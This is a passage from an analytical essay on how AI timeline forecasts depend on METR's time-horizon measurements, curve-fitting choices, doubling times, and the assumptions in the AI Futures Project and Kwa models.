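Until 3 March 2026, METR's code included a penalty on steep curves, equal to the square of β. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularisation, to steady an estimate, but METR had not intended this one to have any real effect. It made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20%. METR called it a mistake and corrected its published results, so it counts as an error rather than an analyst choice. The figure of 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

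METR's penalty pulled each AI's steepness towards zero. Pulling it towards the average for all AIs would have been defensible, because Barry found that this improves predictions and that a stronger pull improves them more. The single-steepness curve is the extreme case, in which every AI has the same steepness.

### Why the selection of tasks matters more

Barry ranks task selection above every analysis choice as a source of uncertainty. METR measures part of its effect with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing task families, tasks and attempts and refits the curve. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports the resulting 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Each change described above for the model's 50% horizon, made alone, gives an estimate inside this interval. Barry's lowest estimate from a combination of changes is 5 hours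 9 minutes, just below the interval, and it uses only private tasks, a noise correction and a 99.5% ceiling.

The interval is so wide because few tasks are long enough to challenge the best AIs, and METR knows least about those. Of the 31 tasks longer than 8 hours, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

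This is the reverse of the finance experiment, where the choice of team mattered about twice as much as sampling error. The comparison may somewhat understate the effect of METR's analysis choices, because one person picked the alternatives and 164 independent teams might have chosen a wider range.

A bootstrap also captures only sampling error. It treats METR's tasks as a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones, but METR decided what kinds of task belong in the pool, and that definitional choice has much larger effects than sampling error. METR (2026) found that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

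Work inside AI companies also seems to give shorter horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's figures on their internal work with the 80% horizons that the same AIs would be expected to have on METR's tasks. The expected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR had not measured those horizons directly, so Naam inferred them from the AIs' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The ratios therefore depend on an additional estimate, but they are still too large for any of Barry's alternative curves to explain.

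METR's newest measurements use longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but they still fall short of people when the work calls for judgement rather than a checkable answer. METR's longer tasks ease the shortage at the top of its range, but the results still depend on which kinds of task it includes.

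### Converting hours into months

If time horizons grow exponentially, a forecaster can convert a disagreement about today's horizon into a disagreement about dates. Because the wait depends on log₂(target / present horizon), multiplying the present horizon by a factor k moves the date by

shift in months = doubling time × log₂ k

This formula does not depend on the target. A 1.5-fold difference is 0.58 doublings, or 2.3 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months and 4.1 months if it doubles every 7. The table converts each change to the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 into months in the same way.

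| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | Doublings | Months, doubling every 4 | Months, doubling every 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks capped at 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower | 0.2 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| One steepness for all AIs | about 8h 20m | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Noise correction | 7h 38m | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Private tasks only | 7h 11m | 0.7 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Private tasks, noise correction and ceiling | 5h 9m | 1.2 | 4.9 | 8.5 |
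| From one end of the 95% interval to the other | 5.3h to 66h | 3.6 | 15 | 25 |

Even the lowest combination moves a forecast by less than nine months. The factor of 40 to 100 for visual computer use equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years at the faster pace and three to four at the slower. For a forecaster who thinks that automating AI research requires that kind of work, the choice of tasks therefore matters much more than the choice of curve.

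### How fast the horizon grows

When analysts refit the data, the doubling time changes much less than the horizons do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carries the uncertainty in human task times through the whole analysis. METR leaves out people's failed attempts, and accounting for them raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, whereas most of Barry's changes lower them. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

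Other refits also give similar doubling times. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* replaces the logistic curve with one that can take any downward-sloping shape, which changes the doubling time of the 50% horizon from 121 days to 130. Moss's model gives 4.3 months, also about 130 days. The doubling time changes little because if every task took twice as long as METR thinks, every AI's horizon would double, and the trend line on a logarithmic chart would move up without getting steeper.

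This protection fails when a change affects some AIs more than others. Barry's noise correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of AIs older than Claude Opus 4.5, but it lowered Opus 4.6's by 36%, or 0.65 doublings. Suppose the horizon had doubled three times in a year, and the correction affected only the last measurement. The corrected horizon would have doubled 2.35 times, so the doubling time would rise from 4 months to 5.1. It would change less if it were estimated from a trend fitted to many AIs instead of from two measurements. ErnestScribbler raises a similar possibility, that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, but this can't be tested with the public data.

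The choice of period matters more than any of these refinements. Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. According to Faisal, METR's November measurements imply about 110 days (3.6 months). Going from a horizon of 12 hours to one of 167 hours, a month of full-time work, takes 3.8 doublings, or 17 months at 135 days per doubling and 26 months at 210. The gap widens with every further doubling, whereas a disagreement over today's horizon shifts all dates by the same amount.

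### Whether the trend is exponential

METR's original analysis covered AIs released between 2019 and March 2025. It compared an exponential trend with a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted much better than either. METR rejects a logistic trend, which would eventually level off, because it sees no slowdown and because small differences in the data would give very different ceilings.

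That comparison ruled out two extreme alternatives but not milder departures from an exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) explains that METR first estimated each AI's horizon, then fitted a trend to the estimates as though they were exact.

Moss estimated the horizons and the trend together, trying four shapes for the trend. One was exponential, two allowed growth to accelerate, and one levelled off. On METR's newer data, all four predicted left-out results about equally well, and their probabilities matched the success rates about equally closely. A member of METR's staff objected that not all the shapes would fit once Moss included the AIs released since 2019, and guessed that the exponential and a slightly accelerating trend would fit best. Moss refitted the models with the older AIs, and the four scores were even closer together, though none of the smooth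 curves fitted a visible bend in the trend around 2024 very well.

Moss also tried a trend that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the data hardly changed the range assumed at the start for that date. METR's finding that a hyperbola fits badly doesn't contradict this, because the two analyses covered different periods and used different methods. Neither analysis supports confidence that growth is exactly exponential. The choice of trend shape matters far more than the choice of curve for each AI. The mean date for reaching a horizon of 125 years is July 2032 with Moss's exponential trend and December 2029 with the simplest accelerating trend.

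More data may not settle the shape of the trend, because it also depends on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian calculated a general ability score for each AI without converting difficulty back into human time. After rescaling, these scores are almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons, so the two scales give the same trend so far. But if the relation between task length and difficulty flattened among tasks that take several weeks, horizons would start to grow faster than exponentially while ability kept rising at the same rate.

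The same difficulty affects evidence of a recent acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. The estimate covers the period since October 2025 and has a range of 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a reader, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph with different model groupings and trend lines. A single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the points quite well. This affects the forecast because a jump may never recur, whereas a steeper slope keeps adding to it. Outsiders can't do much more to settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

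### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Forecasters who simulate the inputs to AI progress need to know how much of that progress comes from better algorithms and how much from more computation. Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly, so analysts usually infer it as whatever progress remains after they account for computation. Their estimates therefore depend on the statistical model they use.

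Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the fact that time horizons and computation had both grown at constant rates. They conclude from this that the time horizon is a power of effective compute. If A is the efficiency of the algorithms, C is training computation and γ is the power, then

log horizon = constant + γ log A + γ log C

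growth of A = (growth of horizon / γ) − growth of C

The estimate of γ comes from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used the same algorithms with different amounts of computation, so any difference in horizon should come from computation. A single value of γ explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after an adjustment for models whose computation was used inefficiently. The resulting estimate is that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year.

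Whitfill and colleagues note that this is consistent with an earlier estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024). That paper measured how well models predict text, compared many model specifications, and found that the computation needed for a given result halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and a different group of colleagues, 2025) used scores on many benchmarks instead and estimated a gain of about 6 times a year. Part of the difference may come from how the papers define progress, since an algorithm can improve performance on benchmarks more than it improves the prediction of text.

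All such estimates also rely on figures for computation, which outsiders often have to guess. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the training computation for its models had typically been too high. If an analyst overestimates the computation behind recent models but not older ones, C appears to grow faster than it did, and the analyst will attribute some of the progress that came from algorithms to computation.

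The next decision is what drives algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that its only input is the computation companies use for experiments. The growth of horizons is then proportional to the growth of computation, so halving one halves the other. The assumption also implies that AI researchers cannot speed up progress without more chips. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable and that it excludes a software-only explosion from the start. An appendix adds human researchers as a second input, and the main result still holds if their number grows at the same rate as computation.

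Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the matter by estimating the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computation, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A large supply of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips if the elasticity is above 1 (substitutes), but the shortage would hold the researchers back if it is below 1 (complements).

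In the baseline model, the companies' data implied that labour and computation are substitutes. A second model accounted for the growing size of the most advanced AI systems, since a company needs more computation each year to run experiments at that scale. With this one change, the same data implied that the two are complements. Both models are reasonable, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether a fixed supply of chips would stop AI from accelerating its own development.

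## Changing assumptions inside AI timeline models

To turn a trend in time horizons into a date, a modeller has to decide what horizon the milestone requires, how fast the inputs to AI progress will grow, and how much AI will speed up its own development. Most of these numbers have to be estimated. The AI Futures Project has published its assumptions, revised them several times in under two years and explained many of the revisions. Because largely the same people wrote each version, comparing the versions shows how much a single assumption can matter.

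### From a benchmark trend to a date

The AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. Its main coding milestone is Automated Coder, the full automation of coding at a leading AI company. The modellers start with METR's trend in 80% time horizons and estimate how much effective compute each doubling has required. They then extend that relationship to the horizon they think Automated Coder needs, which gives an amount of effective compute rather than a date.

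The date comes from simulating how effective compute grows. Training computation follows a forecast made outside the model. Software efficiency depends on coding labour, the computation available for experiments, and research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. As AIs automate more coding tasks, software improves faster, so effective compute grows faster and AIs can automate still more. Limited computation for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding further improvements both slow this loop.

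One structural choice has a large effect on the amount of effective compute required. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) gives the formula. (titotal is a pseudonymous physicist who had criticised the group's earlier model.) Let τ be the number of tenfold increases in effective compute that the next doubling of the horizon takes, and let each later doubling take d times as much as the one before. Then n doublings take

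τ × (1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹) = τ × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

If d is 1, every doubling of the horizon has the same requirement, τ, so growth is exponential and n doublings take nτ. If d is below 1, each doubling requires less than the last, so growth is superexponential. The total requirement can never exceed τ/(1 − d), so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute. Eli Lifland's median estimate for d was 0.92, which puts that limit at 12.5 times the requirement for the first doubling.

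"Exponential" here refers to growth relative to effective compute. Even when d is 1, horizons can grow faster than exponentially in calendar time, because AI speeds up research. titotal objected that the earlier model's "exponential" case was misleading for this reason, and its authors added a qualification to their write-up.

### A five-year gap between two models

The earlier model accompanied the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI as productive as a company's coders would be if each matched the best of them, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies. With every parameter at Lifland's median, the old model gives January 2027 and the new one December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the gap as follows. The last column separates choices from errors.

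| Change from the old model to the new | Approximate delay | What kind of change it was |
|---|---|---|
| Updated parameter estimates | 1 year | Partly new evidence, partly parameter choices |
| Weaker effect of automated research before the milestone | 2 years | Partly errors, partly a structural choice |
| Slower growth of computation and human labour | 1 year | Parameter choices |
| Experiment computation added as an input | 1 year | Structural choice |

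The figures are rounded, and like any stepwise account they could change with the order of the steps.

New evidence accounts for about 0.6 years of the first row, because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the old parameters implied. The group says it left out the strong performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% level, which points in the other direction.

The two years in the second row have two causes. One is a correction to the old model, which implicitly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find. Under that assumption, if AI doubled the speed of research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. The model's developers write that they hadn't realised they were assuming this, so by the definition used so far, the assumption was an error rather than an analyst choice.

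The other cause is how the old model filled in the speed-up from AI between the present and the superhuman coder. Lifland estimated that AI multiplied the speed of research by about 1.1 at the start and would multiply it by 8.5 at the milestone. Halfway there, in terms of effective compute, the code used the geometric mean of the two:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to interpolate the extra speed, which is the multiplier minus one:

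1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The coding bug made AI far more useful in the middle of the forecast than intended. titotal exposed the problem by running the model backwards, which produced multipliers below 1 for past years, implying that early AI tools had slowed research down.

According to the group, the bug accounts for half of the difference in these intermediate speed-ups between the two models. The other half comes from an interpolation method that was more optimistic than the new model but not a mistake. The group doesn't say how much of the two-year delay comes from the speed-ups and how much from diminishing returns. If the speed-ups account for y of the 24 months, and the bug for half of those, the two errors together account for 24 − y/2 months, which is between one and two years.

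Errors explain roughly 20 to 40% of the five-year gap, and new evidence explains another 12%. The remaining half to two thirds comes from defensible choices, if leaving out the computation used for experiments counts as a reasonable simplification. The bug alone accounts for less than the errors as a whole, since the median moved by nine months when the AI Futures Project fixed only the bug in the old model.

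The group also calculated the effect of fixing every bug and weakness that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had identified, and of making a few smaller improvements of its own. With Lifland's parameters, the old model's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The size of the gap also depends on the version of the old model. The January 2027 date assumes superexponential growth. With exponential growth and the same median parameters, the old model gives September 2028, and the gap shrinks from 59 months to 39. This one structural choice therefore accounts for about a third of the difference between the two models. The group used the superexponential version because the new model's median parameters are also superexponential, which makes the comparison closer.

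Forecasters also adjust the results after the simulation has finished. With Lifland's parameters, the new model gave a median of late 2030. He moved his own forecast to mid 2032, mostly to allow for unknown flaws in the model and for possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median and only widened the range. Lifland's adjustment, made outside the model's equations, is as large as some of the modelling changes in the table.

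### Dropping superexponential growth

The cost of switching from superexponential to exponential growth varies widely between settings:

| Model and settings | Superexponential | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* model, Lifland's medians (superhuman coder) | January 2027 | September 2028 |
| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's settings (Automated Coder) | 2029 | 2034 |
| The same, with a doubling time of about 4 months in the exponential case | 2029 | 2030 |
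| AI Futures Model, range reported by Thomas Kwa of METR (Automated Coder) | 2028 | 2049 |

The results differ partly because the comparisons have different starting points. Kokotajlo began with his own preferred degree of superexponential growth. Kwa's 2028 estimate comes from a much more strongly superexponential setting, so his 21-year difference reflects a larger change in the growth assumption than Kokotajlo's five-year difference.

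The horizon required for Automated Coder also matters. At the time, Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of three years, while the model that Kwa criticised had a median requirement of about 125 years. The table below applies the formula with a starting horizon of half an hour and a working year of 2,000 hours. It gives effort in units of the first doubling, and the last column assumes that effective compute grows steadily and the first doubling takes 5.5 months.

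| Required horizon | Effort if d = 1 | Effort if d = 0.92 | Extra time with exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.0 | 7.9 | 22 months |
| 3 years | 13.6 | 8.5 | 28 months |
| 125 years | 18.9 | 9.9 | 50 months |

Raising the requirement from 3 years to 125 adds 5.4 units of time under exponential growth but only 1.5 under superexponential growth, where later doublings take much less time. A forecaster who sets a demanding requirement therefore relies much more on superexponential growth to predict that it will be met soon.

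The full model gives longer delays than this arithmetic, probably because effective compute doesn't grow steadily. The modellers expect computation and labour to grow more slowly over time, so doublings delayed into the 2030s take longer. A higher requirement also postpones the automation that would have sped up research. In the *AI 2027* model, automated research had a much stronger effect and sped up the later doublings, which helps to explain why assuming exponential growth delayed its forecast by only 20 months.

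Kokotajlo's date under exponential growth moves from 2034 to 2030 if the doubling time is about four months, in line with the faster recent trend. The choice of which years of data to extrapolate can therefore undo most of the effect of assuming exponential rather than superexponential growth.

### What titotal and the authors disagree about

titotal's broader argument was that the past data allow too many different futures. In one demonstration, two curves with three parameters each fitted METR's eleven data points closely. By 2030 one had reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The authors agree that one can draw many lines through the data. They put 45% of their original model's weight on superexponential growth, and after the critique they decided that this had been too low, while admitting that their original reasoning was underdeveloped.

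They now rely mainly on two theoretical arguments. One is that AI will eventually outperform humans at coding tasks of every length, so its horizon will be infinite, and an exponential trend never becomes infinite. METR's original paper on time horizons makes the same point. The other is that later doublings should be easier. Going from a horizon of 1,000 years to one of 2,000 depends mostly on skills that apply to almost any long project, such as planning, breaking up a project and noticing mistakes, while going from one minute to two depends more on specialised knowledge, which transfers less well.

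The first argument depends on the definition of a time horizon. The AI Futures Project measures a task's length by how long it takes humans, so an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. Some critics instead measure length by difficulty, such as the number of steps involved. There may always be tasks too difficult for a given AI, so its horizon can stay finite under that definition. Part of the dispute about the growth curve is therefore about what its vertical axis measures.

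Even if one accepts the definition, the argument shows only that growth must become superexponential at some point. Horizons could grow almost exponentially until shortly before they become infinite. The authors think the acceleration will be noticeable earlier, but they have little evidence for choosing the value of d that the model requires.

Lifland tried to estimate d from his own experience of coding projects, without checking what his answers would imply for the forecast. He got about 0.93 by comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks, and about 0.7 by comparing the step from one week to four weeks with the step from one year to four years. If the first doubling takes 5.5 months and effective compute grows steadily, the horizon becomes infinite after 79 months with the first value and 18 months with the second, so his intuitions allow a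 difference of about five years. He settled on a median of 0.92, a reasonable compromise, partly because 0.7 fitted the past poorly.

titotal also pointed out that the present time horizon has no effect on when the old model's horizon becomes infinite. That date depends only on the present doubling time and d. With a doubling time of 4.5 months and d at 0.9, it comes after 45 months, before any speed-up from automated research, whether AIs start at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The authors replied that anyone who lowers the present horizon should also lengthen the present doubling time, since an AI at an earlier point on the curve would be improving more slowly. The reply is sound, and it means that changing the present horizon on its own doesn't properly test the model.

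The two sides disagree most about what to do when evidence is this thin. titotal wants models to have strong theoretical or empirical support before anyone bases decisions on them, and declined to offer an alternative forecast. The forecasters reply that people have to act on some view of the timing, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Neither position settles how much weight to give superexponential growth.

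### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa responded to the sensitivity of the AI Futures Model by building a version without time horizons. The result is the eight-parameter model that METR published in February 2026. It forecasts the fraction of AI research and development tasks that AI can automate, called f, using three equations:

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

f = σ(v × [log(C × S) − log E])

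S is software efficiency, C is computation and L is human labour, so C × S is effective compute. R is the amount of research done. The term L/(1 − f) reflects the assumption that AI does its share, f, of the tasks so quickly that humans can spend all their time on the rest. If AI automates half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much additional labour and computation contribute, and β sets how quickly software improvements become harder to find.

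The last equation gives the share of tasks that AI can automate at a given level of effective compute. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks. The parameter v controls the steepness of the curve. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute, which is 4.5 times as much if 1/v is 1.5 and 67 times as much if 1/v is 4.2.

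| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Fraction automated in January 2026 | 25 to 50% |
| 1/v, slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| β, growing difficulty of software progress | 0.3 to 1 |
| α + ζ, combined returns to labour and computation | 0.8 to 1 |
| α / (α + ζ), labour's share of those returns | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
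| Computation | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029; growth then slows from 2 times a year in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058 |

Kwa calls these numbers educated guesses, based on other models and asking around. The simulation draws the uncertain ones independently from triangular distributions, in which values near the peak are more likely than values at the ends. The median date for automating 99% of the work is 2032, though the note gives both "mid" and "late" in different places. Slow automation and a high β delay the date most. Labour's share matters little because labour and computation are both growing fast.

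Kwa describes the model as deliberately conservative because it assumes that AI approaches full automation but never reaches it, and that extra work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of human work on the others. A third simplification, however, brings the date forward, because computation and labour limit each other slightly less in Kwa's model than in the AI Futures Model. The first version of the note also listed the absence of superexponential growth in time horizons among its conservative assumptions. The revised version, METR (2026), removed it from the list a day later without changing the equations.

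### Testing the claim about 2036

Kwa concludes from experiments with this model and variations on the AI Futures Model that any reasonable timelines model will forecast superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless AI progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it down.

One can check how far the ranges determine this result. To go from an initial fraction f₀ to 99% automation, the natural logarithm of effective compute has to rise by

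(1/v) × [log(0.99/0.01) − log(f₀/(1 − f₀))]

With f₀ and 1/v at the middle of their ranges (37.5% and 2.85), this is 2.85 × 5.11, or 14.6, so effective compute grows about two-million-fold by the milestone. At the start it grows 13-fold a year, because software efficiency grows 5-fold and computation 2.6-fold. If that pace lasted, the milestone would arrive after 5.7 years, in 2031. But the pace slows as improvements get harder to find and companies add computation less quickly. The approximate dates below come from stepping the published equations forward a year at a time, with each input at the middle of its range unless stated otherwise.

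| Setting | Date of the milestone |
|---|---|
| All inputs at their midpoints | Early 2033 |
| Fast automation (1/v = 1.5) | About 2029 |
| Slow automation (1/v = 4.2) | About 2038 |
| Slow automation and β = 1 | Early 2040s |
| Midpoints, but a milestone of 95% automation | 2030 |
| Midpoints, but a milestone of 99.9% automation | 2037 |

Kwa's own input ranges allow dates after 2036. Kwa writes that slow automation can push the date into 2036 if 1/v is above 3.6, but later concludes that this would take both slow automation and a high β. If the triangular distribution for 1/v peaks in the middle, about 10% of the draws are above 3.6. That figure rises to 16% with the range of 2.1 to 4.2 that Kwa says a colleague, David Rein, would use. The model therefore supports a weaker claim, that most combinations of these inputs give a date before 2036.

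The initial growth rate of software efficiency is fixed at fivefold a year, although published estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of two or more. If efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year, as an estimate based on text prediction suggests, the same division by the initial pace would give 7.3 years rather than 5.7.

The choice of milestone matters about as much as the slowness of automation. Under Kwa's assumptions, 99% automation multiplies the human labour on each remaining task by 100, and 99.9% multiplies it by 1,000. These milestones are about four years apart, and nothing in the equations indicates which one corresponds to a superhuman AI researcher. Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact dates, having spent about 15 hours on the project, and thinks the model probably can't be tested against past data because AI automated so little before 2025.

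Kwa had hoped that direct estimates of how much AI speeds up research would narrow the uncertainty. In July, Kwa (2026) estimated this speedup from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code was as good and concise as the old, every economic model Kwa considered implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

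Kwa's estimate of a factor of 2 could mean that progress matched the February model's schedule or was more than a year ahead of it. The model measures uplift as though a company had hired more people. On that measure, a factor of 2 corresponds to 50% automation, which the model reaches in the summer of 2026 under its midpoint settings. But Kwa estimated serial uplift, which is like having the same people work faster and is harder to achieve. The AI Futures Project treats serial uplift in coding as roughly the square root of the uplift from having more people. If the same holds for research, a serial factor of 2 equals a factor of 4 in the model's terms. That implies 75% automation, which the model doesn't reach until late 2027 under the same settings.

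### Three anchors and their agreement

In its first update of 2026, the AI Futures Project kept time horizons at the centre of its model, but Kokotajlo moved his median for Automated Coder earlier, to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his to mid 2030. According to the project, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5, after METR revised its measurements and new AIs stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo also reduced the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

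With d at 0.92, the formula gives a rough idea of how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. The faster doubling time brings the forecast forward by about a year, and the lower requirement by only two or three months, because the last doublings take so little time. So the change based mostly on measurements seems to have had a much larger effect than the one based on an impression.

In August the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to time horizons. All three methods serve to anchor the same model, by fixing how much effective compute Automated Coder requires:

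- The time-horizon method extends METR's trend to the required horizon.
- The uplift method uses the present speed-up in coding and how fast it is growing to set the model's automation curve. The model then gives the level of effective compute at which AI alone can do all the coding.
- The revenue method fits a curve relating an AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and extends it to the revenue that the forecaster expects a company to have when it reaches Automated Coder.

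The authors were surprised that all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the parameters without working out what they implied, and became somewhat more confident as a result. Each author then combined the methods using personal weights, giving uplift the most weight.

In a footnote, the authors acknowledge that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing parameters. They say they tried not to look at the results first, except that Lifland had seen the results of a simplified uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

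The three methods use different data, namely METR's tests of AIs on tasks, employees' reports of how much AI helps them, and how much customers pay. An error in METR's task lengths wouldn't directly affect a revenue forecast. But the methods share everything else in the model, including its forecasts of computation and labour and its equations for software progress. If the growth of computation slowed unexpectedly, all three dates would move later, so their agreement provides no evidence about those shared assumptions.

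The same people also chose the three end points. Nobody has observed the horizon, uplift or revenue that corresponds to Automated Coder. A forecaster who already expects it around 2028 may find values that produce that date more plausible, even without calculating it. Choosing the values without looking at the results prevents deliberate tuning but can't remove that expectation.

Forecasts that extrapolate AI revenue depend on the end point and growth rate the forecaster chooses. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project extended AI revenue from about $20 billion, growing 4.1 times a year, to $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, and got a date of the end of 2031. By August the group was using revenue to forecast a narrower milestone, with a different end point and a median growth rate of 5 to 7 times a year. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the group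 expected it to slow. Each of these choices is defensible, and together they can move the forecast date by years.

Fast growth also makes agreement easier to reach. If revenue grows sixfold a year, two forecasters whose end points differ by a factor of ten will give dates only 15 months apart. With Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time for uplift minus one, doubling the required value adds only five months. Forecasts based on different quantities growing this fast will tend to give dates within a few years of each other, even when the end points are rough guesses. The agreement is therefore better evidence against a date in the 2040s than for 2028 rather than 2030.

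The three methods therefore provide less independent evidence than three separate teams would, but more than three runs of one method. A stricter test would have one group choose the end points and another choose the growth rates, with neither seeing the other's numbers or the resulting dates.

In the August update, Kokotajlo also counted a fourth calculation as agreeing with the other three. It puts the arrival of Automated Coder in mid 2027 if events keep moving at 75% of the pace of the *AI 2027* scenario, and in early 2028 if they move at 60% of that pace. This calculation isn't independent either, because it takes the spacing of events from a scenario that the same group wrote.

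## Comparing timeline models and swapping their inputs

Models by different people give a wider range of dates than the AI Futures Project's successive model versions. But they differ in milestone, structure and inputs, so comparing their headline dates can't show which difference matters. Researchers have learned more by running one model's equations with someone else's inputs.

### Five models

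Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, written at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford the computation to train transformative AI. Transformative AI is AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated the computation needed from biological anchors, such as the computation a brain performs over a human lifetime and the computation performed over the whole of evolution. The anchors ranged from 10^24 to 10^52 arithmetic operations, and Cotra combined them in a weighted average.

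Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published a similar model called the Direct Approach in 2023. It replaces the biology with scaling laws, which relate training computation to how well an AI predicts text. The modellers ask how much computation would make an AI's scientific writing so good that a judge would need to read a great deal of it to tell it from an expert's. In both models, the milestone arrives in the first year when

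efficiency of algorithms × spending on the largest training run × operations per dollar > operations required

Tom Davidson's full takeoff model (2023) sets the requirement much as Cotra did, but adds a feedback loop in which AIs that can do part of the research speed up progress in chips and software. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds a model of the world economy, in which AI automates work, output grows, and some of the extra output pays for more AI. Davidson's earlier semi-informative priors model (2021) includes no mechanism and estimates the chance of AGI mainly from how long researchers have tried and failed to build it.

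| Model | Milestone | Main assumption | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Affordable computation for transformative AI | Biology indicates the computation needed | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors (2021) | AGI | Past failures are the main evidence | After 2100 |
| Full takeoff model (2023) | AI able to automate the whole economy | As in biological anchors, plus feedback from AI to research | Early 2040s |
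| Direct Approach (2023) | Enough computation for transformative AI | Scaling laws limit the computation needed | 2036, later revised to 2029 |
| GATE (2025) | Automation of all economic tasks | The world invests in AI optimally | None; most tasks automatable within two decades |

Most of these dates are now history. Cotra moved to a personal median of 2040 as early as 2022.

*GATE*'s dates also estimate how fast automation could come if the world invested as much as would pay off. They are therefore not ordinary forecasts, and the other modellers estimated a different quantity. In *GATE*, all investment decisions are made by a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who maximises the long-run value of people's consumption. Epoch AI puts the planner's best investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion and compares that with the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate project. The default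 scenario also had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, according to the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*.

### Mechanisms and base rates

The widest gap in the table is between the models of a mechanism and the one that relies on a base rate. Semi-informative priors treat AI research as a series of trials, for example one per year, each of which could have produced AGI. If the chance of success on the first trial was 1/(b + 1) and n trials have failed, then

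chance that the next m trials all fail = (b + n) / (b + n + m)

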